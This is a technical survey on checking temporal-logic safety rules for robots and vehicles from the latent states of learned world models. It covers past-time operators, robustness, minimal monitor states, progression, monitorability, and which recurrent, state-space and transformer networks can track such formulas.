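# Checking temporal-logic safety requirements from the latent states of learned models

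## Requirements about histories, and the latents they must be read from

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how conditions may change over time, for example that something never happens, that one event follows another, or that a state lasts until some other condition ends it. Engineers use it to write safety requirements for cars, aircraft and robots, and to build monitors, which are procedures that follow an execution step by step and report whether a requirement holds. A conventional monitor receives the quantities in its requirement, such as a distance or a speed, as numbers. A robot that learns from camera images may not have these numbers. At each time step, its learned model turns the camera images so far into a vector, called a latent, whose coordinates are unlabeled. A rule like "after a pedestrian has been near, stay slow for three steps" must then be checked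 from a sequence of these vectors. Whether this works depends on how much of the past the rule involves and how much of it the vectors contain.

### Rules about a state, and rules about an order or a delay

Plenty of safety rules have nothing to do with the past. *SanDRA* (2025), a safety layer for cars whose decisions come from a language model, includes the German rule that a driver must keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. As a formula, the smallest lawful gap is

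$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2|a|} - \frac{v_{\text{obs}}^2}{2|a_{\text{obs}}|} + v\,t_d$$

where $v$ and $v_{\text{obs}}$ are the speeds of the car and of the vehicle ahead, $|a|$ and $|a_{\text{obs}}|$ are the hardest braking each can manage, and $t_d$ is the reaction time. This is the car's own braking distance, minus the other's, plus the road it covers before it reacts. (For two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes only the last term survives.) Positions and speeds at one instant settle whether the car obeys the rule at that instant.

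Under § 46.2-859 of the Code of Virginia, by contrast, a driver who approaches a school bus that has stopped to take on or let off children must stop and stay stopped until everyone is clear of the road and the bus is moving again. A snapshot of an empty road and a bus at rest does not show whether children have just got off, so it does not show whether a driver who pulls away is breaking the law. The statute reduces this problem by treating an active warning device on the bus as prima facie evidence that it stopped for passengers, but most histories have no such visible sign. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate Virginia's driving code into temporal logic and found that 11.3% of the sections contain a duty like this one, to reach some state and keep it until a condition occurs.

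Household robots need the same mixture of rules. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote safety rules for simulated kitchens and living rooms and sorted them by form. "The oven is never on while kitchen paper is nearby" forbids a state. "If the oven is on, it must eventually be off" and "an unplugged appliance stays off until someone plugs it in" constrain the order of events. "The oven is off within ten minutes" constrains a delay. They described rules of this last form but left them out of their tests because the simulators did not keep time accurately enough.

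### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, starts from atomic predicates, which are basic conditions on the world at one time step, such as "the oven is on". A trace is the sequence of values these predicates take over time. A temporal formula is a requirement on a trace, built from atomic predicates, "not", "and", "or" and a few temporal operators. "Next φ" means that φ holds one step later. "φ until ψ" means that ψ holds at some point, now or later, and φ holds at every step before that. The other two common operators are defined using "until". "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ".

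Definitions of "φ until ψ" differ on whether φ must still hold at the step when ψ becomes true. In *RTAMT*, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) require φ only up to the step before, so a driver who must wait until a bus moves off may move off at the same step as the bus. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) also require φ at that step, so the driver would have to wait one step longer.

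A real rule soon needs several operators at once. The Code of Virginia's *§ 46.2-829. Approach of law-enforcement or fire-fighting vehicles, rescue vehicles, or ambulances* tells drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle and remain there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. Saha and colleagues obtained this formula for it:

always ( (E and not officer) → eventually ( S and ( (S until R) or always S ) ) )

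Here E means that an emergency vehicle is approaching with lights and siren, S that the car stands at the edge of the road clear of any junction, and R that E has ended or an officer is directing traffic. The clause "or always S" covers the case in which R never comes. The formula is too permissive because it replaces the statute's "as quickly as traffic and other highway conditions permit" with "eventually", which sets no deadline. A driver who ignores the siren and pulls over a minute after the ambulance has gone satisfies the formula, since S and R then both hold and the "until" is met immediately. Saha and colleagues evaluated their formulas by taking a shortest trace that violates each one and asking human raters whether it also violates the law, which it did for 89 of 106 sections. This evaluation can detect a formula that forbids something lawful, but not one that, like this one, permits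 something unlawful.

Pnueli's logic is defined over infinite traces, but robots have finite missions. A finite-trace version of the logic uses the same symbols, with slightly different consequences. For example, a formula might say that φ holds now, and that whenever φ holds, it fails at the next step and holds at the one after. On an infinite trace, this means φ holds at every second step. No finite trace satisfies the formula, because every step where φ holds requires φ to hold again two steps later.

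### Looking backwards

A monitor in the middle of a run has observed only past states, so it must wait for later states to evaluate future operators. For example, it can never report a violation of "if the oven is on, it must eventually be off" before the run is over, because the oven may still be turned off later.

Past-time operators avoid the wait. *Reelay* (2026), a monitoring tool, defines them much as ordinary English does. "Previous φ" holds if φ held one step ago. "Once φ" holds if φ has held at least once up to and including now, and "historically φ" holds if φ has held at every step so far. "φ since ψ" holds if ψ held at some point and φ has held continuously from then on. A formula built only from these operators is a past-time formula, so its value at time t depends on nothing after t. The duty behind the school bus is easy to write as one: if "not yet released" has held since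 "passengers getting off", the car must be at rest.

Some future formulas also have past-time equivalents, but these can only be checked after a delay. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a translation that works whenever the future window is bounded. For example, "Every request gets a grant within five steps" becomes "if there was a request exactly five steps ago, there has been a grant at some step since", which gives the same answer five steps later. The translation works for the ten-minute oven rule but not for the open-ended one.

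A formula's horizon is the number of past steps needed to evaluate it. Horizons add under nesting, so "once in the last three steps, historically for four steps before that" has a horizon of seven. A plain "since" has no finite horizon, because a bus may stand for any length of time, but this does not determine how much of that past a monitor must store.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

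Distances and speeds are real numbers, but a true-or-false verdict doesn't show how close they were to the limit. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, extends linear temporal logic with atomic predicates of the form "f(x) > c", where f is a function of the measured quantities and c a threshold, and with time intervals on the temporal operators. Besides a truth value, each formula can be given a robustness, a real number that measures by how much a trace satisfies the formula (if positive) or violates it (if negative). The table gives the rules for computing robustness. In it, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at step t, and an interval [a, b] on a past operator covers the steps from t − b to t − a.

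| Formula | It holds at step t if | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) > c | f exceeds c at t | f(x) − c |
| not φ | φ fails | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both hold | min of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds | max of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| historically[a, b] φ | φ held at every step of the window | min of ρ(φ, ·) over the window |
| once[a, b] φ | φ held at some step of the window | max of ρ(φ, ·) over the window |
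| φ since ψ | ψ held at some s ≤ t, and φ at every step after s up to t | max over s of: min of ρ(ψ, s) and the smallest ρ(φ, ·) after s up to t |

The future operators follow the same rules, but with the window after t instead of before it. As Chevallier and colleagues explain, all these rules take a minimum where the true-or-false definition has "all", because a set of conditions that must all hold is only as strong as its weakest member, and a maximum where the definition has "some".

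Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate the result with a controller whose output must always stay at or below 1.1. One run has robustness +0.048, meaning the output peaked 0.048 below the limit. Another has robustness −0.198, meaning the output exceeded the limit by as much as 0.198. Whether a robustness of exactly zero satisfies the requirement is a matter of convention. Chevallier and colleagues treat it as undecided, whereas Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, count it as satisfied.

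Robustness depends on the times at which the trace was sampled. A monitor evaluates a formula only at those times, and Chevallier and colleagues point out that the choice of times can make the same formula true or false of the same motion. For example, if a pedestrian steps close and back again between two camera frames, no trace built from those frames contains the event.

### A pedestrian example

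Take the rule "if a pedestrian was within 2 m now or in the last two steps, speed must be at most 1 m/s". Let d be the distance to the pedestrian in metres and v the speed in metres per second. In past-time form the rule is

once[0, 2] (d < 2) → v ≤ 1

An implication "A → B" means "not A, or B", and "not once near" means "historically not near". The rule therefore says that d has been at least 2 for three steps running, or v is at most 1. From the table its robustness is

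$$\rho_t = \max\Big(\min_{t-2\,\le\, s\,\le\, t}(d_s - 2),\; 1 - v_t\Big)$$

and its horizon is two. Here it is on a trace of five steps, where the windows at the first two steps contain only the steps that exist:

| Step | d | v | d − 2 | Min over the window | 1 − v | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
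| 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

At step 2 the pedestrian comes within 1.5 m and the vehicle is slow, so the rule is satisfied. At step 4 the vehicle breaks the rule by speeding up to 2.0 m/s one step too early. At step 5 it goes faster still, which the rule allows because the close encounter is no longer in the window.

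If the pedestrian had been 3.0 m away at step 2 and everything else had stayed the same, the minimum over the window at step 4 would be 1.0, and so would the robustness. In both cases the pedestrian is at 3.5 m and the vehicle is moving at 2.0 m/s at step 4, and the rest of the world is identical too, yet the vehicle violates the rule in one case and satisfies it by a metre in the other. It is therefore impossible to tell which case it is from a camera frame taken at step 4, or even from complete knowledge of the physical state at that step.

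The −0.5 comes from the distance at step 2, which is no longer visible by the time the violation occurs. It is in metres, while the −1.0 from the other half of the formula is in metres per second. Because the maximum compares the two, the size of a robustness value depends on the choice of units, though its sign does not.

### Encoders, latents, world models and probes

The example so far has assumed that d and v are given. In the pedestrian crossing that Hoxha and colleagues simulate, the monitor receives 64-by-64-pixel overhead images, but the requirements are about clearances and speeds, which the pixel values don't give directly.

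An encoder is a neural network that compresses an observation, typically an image, into a much shorter vector. If it works on one frame at a time, its output can reflect only what that frame shows, which excludes velocity and where the pedestrian stood two steps ago. Models that have to predict therefore add a component with memory. A recurrent network computes its new vector, called a recurrent latent, from its previous vector and the newest observation, so anything seen earlier can in principle persist in it. The models trained in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead use a transformer, a network with direct access to the earlier steps in its context. In both designs, the latent at step t is a function of the observations up to t, and the sequence of these vectors is the latent trajectory. Because the vector has a fixed size and the history keeps growing,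 some of the history must be lost.

A world model is a learned model that encodes observations into latents and predicts how the latents will change under an agent's actions, so the agent can try out a plan in the latent space before it moves. Encoding the current observation and predicting the effect of an action should give the same latent as taking that action and encoding the next observation. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) defines a faithful model by this condition and tests models against it in deliberately simple environments. None of the state-of-the-art models in the study solved its task by modelling the environment's dynamics faithfully.

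Training does not label the coordinates of a latent, so researchers use probes to find out what it contains. A probe is a small predictor, often linear, trained to read a stated quantity from the frozen vector. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports both linear and non-linear probes for physical quantities. What a probe finds can depend heavily on how the model was trained, and giving a model a sensor reading as input does not ensure that the information can be read from its latent. Tan and colleagues show this in a simulation where a robot finger pushes objects that look alike but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. When a model received touch signals as input, a linear probe could not recover stiffness from its latent. The probe's R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing the average, was −0.01. For a model that had to predict touch but never received it as input, R² was 0.43.

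They also found that a model's forecasts can track a quantity that a linear probe reads only weakly, and can get wrong a quantity that the probe reads almost perfectly. A monitor of what has already happened needs the quantity to be readable from the latents. If the formula is about futures that the model predicts, the forecasts must also be right.

### Why the formulas need a link to the latents

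Latent-space safety methods often do not use formulas. The safety filters that *AnySafe* (2025) builds on use a classifier that labels each latent vector as a failure or not. That suits a rule that forbids a state, provided the latent contains the state, which it may not. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes latents that fail to encode a temperature because ordinary colour images barely reveal it, and controllers that consequently fail to steer away from danger. For a rule about a history, the single vector the classifier receives would have to contain the relevant past.

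The meaning of a temporal formula depends on its atomic predicates, and a latent vector doesn't come with any. Anyone who wants to verify safety on a learned world model must therefore define how latents map to predicates, and errors in that mapping become errors in the verdict. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should build a symbolic abstraction for verification alongside the predictive model. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) implements the mapping with probes. In its experiments, a simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid whose centre cell is normally off limits. Probes read the cube's position from the world model's predicted latents, a legal reasoner works on the resulting facts, and the planner discards moves that the reasoner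 forbids. Over 400 runs, the arm complied with the law in 64.7%, nearly six times as often as without the legal layer, and adding a safety margin for perception error raised that to 88.7%. Some failures occurred because the model predicted that the cube would stop in a lawful position, but the actual push sent it into the centre.

One rule in that experiment depends on whether the cube has passed through the centre earlier in the run. Waldner and colleagues took this fact from the simulator's records, not from the latents. Outside a simulator there are no such records, so the history has to come from another source.

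The history can be kept outside the model or in the latent itself. In the pedestrian example, a probe could read d and v from the latent at every step, and an ordinary program could store the last three distances and apply the formula. This is per-step decoding. Alternatively, a probe could try to read the −0.5 at step 4 directly from the latent at step 4. This is single-latent decoding, and it can succeed only if that latent still contains information about the close encounter at step 2, which training may not have rewarded the model for keeping.

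## What a monitor must remember about the past

A monitor that stores the whole trace and re-evaluates its formula at every step needs more and more memory, and most of what it stores soon stops affecting the verdict. For example, once a stopped school bus has moved off, no later verdict depends on how long it stood there. The memory a formula needs can be defined exactly, and the same definition applies to a program that stores a few bits and to a latent vector.

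### Histories that no continuation separates

A monitor can safely treat two histories as one if every continuation, including the empty one, leads to the same verdict after both. If some continuation leads to different verdicts, a monitor that merges them will be wrong about at least one. The monitor state after a history is therefore the class of all histories that no continuation separates from it. John Myhill and Anil Nerode used this equivalence in the late 1950s to show that a machine with finitely many states can recognise a set of sequences exactly when the set has finitely many classes. The smallest such machine has one state per class.

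Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Abstract Monitors for Quantitative Specifications*, extend the idea to real-valued verdicts such as robustness. If π(s) is the value of a finite trace s, and sr is s followed by r, then

$$s_1 \sim s_2 \iff \pi(s_1 r) = \pi(s_2 r)\ \text{ for every continuation } r$$

They prove that the monitor with one state per class is the unique smallest one that makes no errors. A monitor's next state depends only on its present state and the new observation, so if two histories reach the same state, they will still share a state after any identical sequence of further observations. If the monitor is never wrong, the two histories must have the same value after every continuation, which makes them equivalent. Any error-free monitor must therefore use different states for histories in different classes.

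### Four states for the pedestrian rule

Consider the pedestrian rule with true-or-false predicates, and ask at each step whether it has held at every step so far. Call the pedestrian near if d < 2 and far otherwise, and the vehicle slow if v ≤ 1 and fast otherwise. Four states are enough:

| State | Then far, slow | Then far, fast | Then near, slow | Then near, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (near two or more steps ago, or never) | clear | clear | near now | violated |
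| Near now | near one step ago | violated | near now | violated |
| Near one step ago | clear | violated | near now | violated |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

Three states would be too few. A fast step with the pedestrian far away breaks the rule from "near now" and "near one step ago" but not from "clear", and telling the first two apart takes two steps. In the example trace, the rule holds at both step 2 and step 3, so the verdict is the same. Suppose that in the next two steps the pedestrian stays 3 m away while the vehicle drives at 0.9 m/s and then at 2.0 m/s. The vehicle breaks the rule if these steps follow step 2, because the close encounter is still in the window when the vehicle speeds up, but not if they follow step 3. The verdict therefore contains less information than the monitor state. Robustness doesn't supply the missing information, and here it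 is higher at step 2 (0.2), where the next two steps lead to a violation, than at step 3 (0.1), where they don't.

The number of states also depends on which question the monitor answers. In Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, the term recurrent monitoring means asking at each step whether the formula holds at that step, so that an alarm can stop and later start again. For the pedestrian rule this question has six classes, because the time since the last close encounter goes on mattering after a violation. (A monitor that announces its verdict while reading a step, and doesn't have to store it, needs only three.)

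The gap is much wider for other rules. One example is "every request gets a grant within five steps", where a grant answers all requests made up to then. To check whether the rule has held so far, a monitor needs to track only the age of the oldest unanswered request, which gives seven states: no open request, five possible ages, and violated. To judge separately at each step whether the request made five steps earlier got its grant, it must track which of the last six steps contain an unanswered request, which gives 64 possibilities.

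### Updating a past-time formula

Past-time operators are convenient because their new value follows from their old one. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, built a program generator at NASA's Ames Research Center on this fact. The updates are:

- "Once φ" holds if φ holds now or "once φ" held one step ago.
- "Historically φ" holds if φ holds now and "historically φ" held one step ago.
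- "φ since ψ" holds if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and "φ since ψ" held one step ago.

The generated program keeps two arrays, which hold the value of every subformula at the previous step and at the current step. It fills the current array from the smallest subformulas upwards, reports the value of the whole formula, and copies the current array over the previous one. Havelund and Roşu then noticed that most of the stored values are never used again. Their worked example has nine subformulas but needs only three bits from the previous step, one for each temporal operator. Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* later gave a general algorithm whose memory grows with the number of past operators, not with the length of the formula.

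The horizon of a formula is therefore a poor guide to how much memory its monitor needs. The school-bus duty has no finite horizon, yet it needs only one bit. A bounded window can need more, because it unfolds into a chain of "previous" operators. In this form, the pedestrian rule needs three bits: whether the pedestrian is near now, whether the pedestrian was near one step ago, and whether the rule has held so far. These bits have eight combinations, but the monitor has only four states, because the second bit doesn't matter if the pedestrian is near now, and neither of the first two matters after a violation.

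For robustness, the same updates work with a maximum in place of "or" and a minimum in place of "and". The pedestrian monitor then stores the last two values of d − 2, which will still be in the window at the next step, and the smallest robustness so far:

| Step | Stored values of d − 2 | Robustness at this step | Running minimum | Boolean state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | clear |
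| 2 | 2.0, −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | near now |
| 3 | −0.5, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | near one step ago |
| 4 | 1.0, 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | violated |
| 5 | 1.5, 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | violated |

Even these three numbers contain slightly more information than the monitor state. After step 2, the stored 2.0 can't affect anything, because the smaller −0.5 stays in the window longer. After step 4, any two stored values above −0.5 would give the same running minimum under every continuation.

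Because distances are real numbers, there are infinitely many classes, so an exact monitor for this robustness is not finite-state by the definition in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023). This matters little in practice. If the sensors have a limited range and the monitor rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1, it has finitely many states and its output is off by at most 0.05. Henzinger and colleagues study such trade-offs between memory and accuracy in general. If a monitor's output is always within δ of the true value, any two histories that share a state have true values within 2δ of each other. They also found that the smallest monitor for a given error need not be unique, and that merging states of the exact monitor doesn't always produce one. A network trained to approximate robustness may therefore organise its memory quite differently from the exact monitor and still be accurate.

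### Progression and automata

Formulas with future operators need another method, called progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what the remaining steps must satisfy. Atomic predicates become true or false. "Next φ" becomes φ. "Always φ" becomes both the progressed form of φ and "always φ". "φ until ψ" becomes a formula that holds if either the progressed form of ψ holds, or both the progressed form of φ and "φ until ψ" hold.

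In future form the pedestrian rule is "always: if near, then slow now, slow at the next step and slow at the step after that", where the run may end before those steps come. Call this formula R. Progression turns it into only four different formulas:

| State | What the remaining steps must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Clear | R |
| Near now | R, and slow at the next two steps |
| Near one step ago | R, and slow at the next step |
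| Violated | false |

These are the four states of the machine above, written as obligations. This correspondence holds in general. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for finite traces, progressing a formula through a history has the same effect as moving the start state of the original formula's automaton along that history. The progressed formula can grow exponentially in length, but its smallest automaton is never larger than the original automaton.

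The growth of the text is a practical problem because two formulas that look different may describe the same state. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives an example in which progression produces a formula that is always true but can be recognised as such only after logical simplification. A suitable normal form makes the list of formulas finite, and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) bounds its length by $2^{2^n}$, where n is at most twice the size of the formula plus two. This bound is enormous, but De Giacomo and colleagues note that automata rarely come near the worst case.

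Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, compared progression with automata on about 8,100 formula-trace pairs. The two methods gave the same verdicts wherever both finished. On large formulas mined from business records, the automaton method finished within three minutes for 2,621 of 3,637 pairs, and progression did for 3,535. The automaton method was about twice as fast on formulas that both could handle. Either method would work for a few short driving or household rules.

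### Which verdicts a finite run can settle

In the middle of a run, the usual verdict on a future formula has three possible values: "true" if every continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. A safety property is a requirement whose violations always show in some finite prefix, after which nothing can repair them. A co-safety property is one whose satisfaction always shows in some finite prefix. On runs with no fixed end, the possibilities are:

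| Requirement | Can a prefix prove it satisfied? | Can a prefix prove it violated? |
|---|---|---|
| The oven is never on near kitchen paper | no | yes |
| The oven is off at some time | yes | no |
| The oven is off at some time in the first ten minutes | yes | yes |
| Every request eventually gets a grant | no | no |

The last requirement is the standard example of an unmonitorable formula. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* that a later request can overturn any verdict of "satisfied", and a later grant can overturn any verdict of "violated". If the requirement has a deadline of five time units, a monitor can detect a violation when the deadline passes.

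One test uses only the text of a formula. The formula is rewritten with "not", "and" and "until" as its only operators, and the negations enclosing each "until" that has no time limit are counted. A monitor can detect every violation if all the counts are odd, and every satisfaction if all are even. "Every request eventually gets a grant" meets neither condition, because it has one unlimited "until" inside one negation and another inside two. Putting a deadline on the grant leaves only the "until" inside one negation, so a monitor can then detect every violation.

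Definitions of monitorability vary. Amara and colleagues require a monitor that catches every violation, or one that catches every satisfaction. Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, use a weaker condition, under which every prefix must have some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. "The oven is never on near paper, and the door is open at some time" meets the weaker condition, because switching the oven on near paper at any point would violate the rule. It fails the stricter one, because a door that stays shut forever also violates the rule, but no prefix can show this. Mascle and colleagues report that 44% of the formulas in a well-known set of monitoring experiments are unmonitorable even by the weaker condition.

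For finite missions, Winkler and colleagues split "unknown" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", according to what the verdict would be if the run stopped now. A robot that has left the oven on currently violates "if the oven is on, it must eventually be off". This verdict is useful but does not yet justify an alarm.

Past-time formulas avoid these difficulties and need only a fixed amount of memory. Kallwies and colleagues point out that for unrestricted future formulas, no fixed amount of memory is enough in general to give a verdict for every step. Using only past-time formulas also gives up less than one might expect. Roşu proves that the safety properties are exactly the requirements of the form "always P", where P is a condition on the past, although some of these conditions are too complicated for any past-time formula and some are not computable at all.

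A bounded future formula also needs only finite memory, and the delay before its verdict depends on how the rule is written. *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with simulated drives, some of which end in a collision. The shortest formula that separates safe from unsafe drives requires the car to brake at least once in every three seconds, so a monitor may have to wait three seconds for a verdict. A longer formula, "if an obstacle is too close, brake within one second", separates them equally well and cuts the maximum wait to one second.

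A monitor that uses a model of the vehicle's dynamics can reach a verdict earlier. Han, Li and Yin (2026), in *Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic*, count a run as a violation as soon as no control input could still satisfy the formula. Under this rule, a car moving too fast to stop before a barrier has already failed, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

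### Three questions about decoding

"Can the rule be read from the latents?" may mean three different things, and the answers can differ for the same model. Here they are for the pedestrian rule at step 3:

| What a probe reads from the latent | Correct answer at step 3 | What stores the past |
|---|---|---|
| The atomic predicates | far, slow | an external monitor |
| The formula's value | satisfied so far | the model, as far as this verdict requires |
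| The monitor state | near one step ago, no violation | the model, as far as any later verdict requires |

With per-step decoding, the external monitor can use the four-state table, and the latent needs to contain only the present distance and speed. Reinforcement learning can split the work in a similar way, because an agent trained to satisfy a temporal formula also needs to know what has already happened. Earlier methods fed it a list of past states, which becomes unwieldy when the horizon is long. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) instead give the agent its current positions in an automaton, with clock readings. In their simulations, agents with this compact memory learned faster and satisfied long-horizon formulas more often.

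An external monitor may still be unable to observe a predicate at some step, for instance when a van blocks the view of the pedestrian. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) progresses the formula once for each possible value of the hidden predicates and requires all the resulting obligations to hold. If the view is blocked while the vehicle is slow and the state is "clear", the monitor must move to "near now" and require two more slow steps, whether or not a pedestrian was there.

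Even if every predicate in a formula can be decoded from a single latent, the formula's value may not be, because it can depend on earlier steps. For example, the latent of a single-frame encoder can contain the current distance but not an earlier encounter. It is also possible to decode the formula's value without being able to decode its predicates, since a latent could represent "two more slow steps required" without the exact distance that led to this requirement.

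The monitor state determines the formula's value, so a latent that contains the state also contains the value. Steps 2 and 3 have the same value but different states, so the value at a single step is not enough to recover the state. A probe that correctly reads "satisfied" at both steps is therefore no evidence that the latent distinguishes the two states.

For a recurrent latent, though, success at every step would be strong evidence. Such a latent updates the same way as a monitor's state, so the proof by Henzinger and colleagues applies to it too. Suppose two histories had different monitor states but the same latent. If the same images can follow both, some sequence of those images leads to a different correct verdict for each history. The latents remain identical throughout, so the probe gives the same answer for both histories and is wrong about one of them. Therefore, if a probe is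 right about the formula's value after every possible history, different monitor states must have different latents, though a linear probe may not be able to read the state from them.

The argument doesn't apply to a transformer, because a transformer could recompute the verdict at each step from the earlier steps in its context, without keeping the monitor state in its latest latent.

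## Whether a recurrent latent holds that memory, and how to test it

A recurrent latent has enough room to store the monitor state. The pedestrian rule's four monitor states fit in two bits and the request rule's 64 possibilities fit in six, while a latent has dozens or hundreds of coordinates. However, the network's fixed rule for updating its latent may be too simple to update a monitor state correctly. Even a network that could do this may not learn to, because it is trained for a different objective.

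### Which networks can track a temporal formula

A temporal formula on finite traces defines the set of sequences that satisfy it. Hans Kamp in 1968 and Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert in 1971 worked out which sets these can be. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) combines these results: linear temporal logic defines exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of sequences that can be built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, without the "star" that stands for any number of repetitions. For example, the sequences ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free set, because they are the ones that start with a, end with b and never have the same letter twice in a row. The set of even-length sequences of a's is not star-free.

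The difference shows in the smallest machine for each set. If a star-free machine receives the same block of inputs repeatedly, its state eventually stops changing. In the pedestrian machine, for example, repeated "far, slow" steps lead from "near now" to "near one step ago" and then to "clear", and the machine stays there. A machine that checks whether a door has opened an even number of times switches between two states every time the door opens. No temporal formula expresses that condition, but few safety rules include it.

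Classical recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which pass the old latent and the new input through a nonlinear function, can imitate any finite automaton and therefore track any temporal formula. They can also handle harder tasks. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that only nonlinear recurrent networks learned to tell whether two points of a graph are connected. But nonlinear networks are slow on long sequences because they have to process them largely one step at a time. Many newer models therefore use a linear update, and it is less certain that these can track every temporal formula.

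State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are the main example. In the common version, each coordinate h of the latent has its own update

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

where x is the input, a is called the gate and b the increment. One such coordinate is enough for the school-bus duty, "not yet released" since "passengers getting off":

| What the step shows | Gate a | Increment b | New value of h |
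|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers getting off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody getting off, not yet released | 1 | 0 | unchanged |
| Released | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car must be at rest whenever h is 1. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) extends this to every past-time formula. It gives each subformula its own coordinate and computes the smaller subformulas in the lower layers, so the number of layers matches the nesting depth. The network's weights encode almost the same program that Havelund and Roşu generate.

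Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, prove that with finite precision and non-negative gates, as in Mamba, these models can track the star-free languages and no other regular ones. The limit arises because, when the same input repeats, a coordinate with a non-negative gate can only keep moving in one direction or settle, so it cannot alternate as the door counter must.

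Trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on 27 formal languages with sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested it on sequences of 51 to 100. Mamba was perfect on the 11 star-free languages and poor on the seven regular languages that are not star-free, while LSTMs were perfect on all 27. They also tested whether a model could recall the last bit written, however long ago that was, which is what the coordinate for the school bus does. A small Mamba reached zero errors after about 1,400 training steps, while transformers in an earlier experiment still made occasional mistakes after 10,000.

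The gate has to depend on the input for this to work. Some state-space models, such as S4 and RetNet, use the same gate at every step. Alsmann and colleagues show that these models can compute "previous", "once" and "historically", which is all the pedestrian rule needs. They conjecture, but could not prove, that such models cannot compute "since". If they are right, a world model built on S4 could track the pedestrian rule but not the school bus rule.

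Results for transformers depend heavily on the assumptions. Yang and colleagues prove that transformers match linear temporal logic exactly if each attention head looks at a single earlier position. Real attention takes a weighted average over many positions. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, analyse transformers with this kind of attention, fixed precision and no information about position, and find that they can only compute formulas whose sole temporal operator is "once". An average over the past can show that something happened but has trouble showing which of two things happened last. The automata that match these formulas never return to a state they have left. These transformers therefore cannot compute the pedestrian machine, which returns to "clear" after every encounter, or the school-bus duty, which ends and can begin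 again.

Attention over a short window avoids part of the problem. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) proves that heads restricted to the last k positions compute exactly the formulas built from "previous" operators that reach back at most k steps. Such heads can therefore check whether the vehicle breaks the pedestrian rule at the current step, but they can't check the school-bus duty, because the bus may stay stopped for longer than any fixed window.

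*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests this at a much larger scale. In its benchmark, StateBench, models must give the final values of several variables after a long series of assignments. It has four levels of difficulty, and the second corresponds to linear temporal logic. The models had 275 million parameters and trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. At the temporal-logic level, the recurrent models and the hybrids of recurrence and attention still worked at 64,000 assignments, which at ten frames per second would be nearly two hours of driving. Transformers without position information started to fail just past 256 assignments, and those with the usual rotary position encoding started to fail at about ten times that length.

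Li and Cotterell report that their transformers generalised perfectly to longer sequences on every language they should be able to recognise in theory. The StateBench transformers degraded even at the easiest level, which should also be within their theoretical ability. The extreme length of the sequences may explain this. For a monitor that has to run all day, the StateBench result seems safer to plan with.

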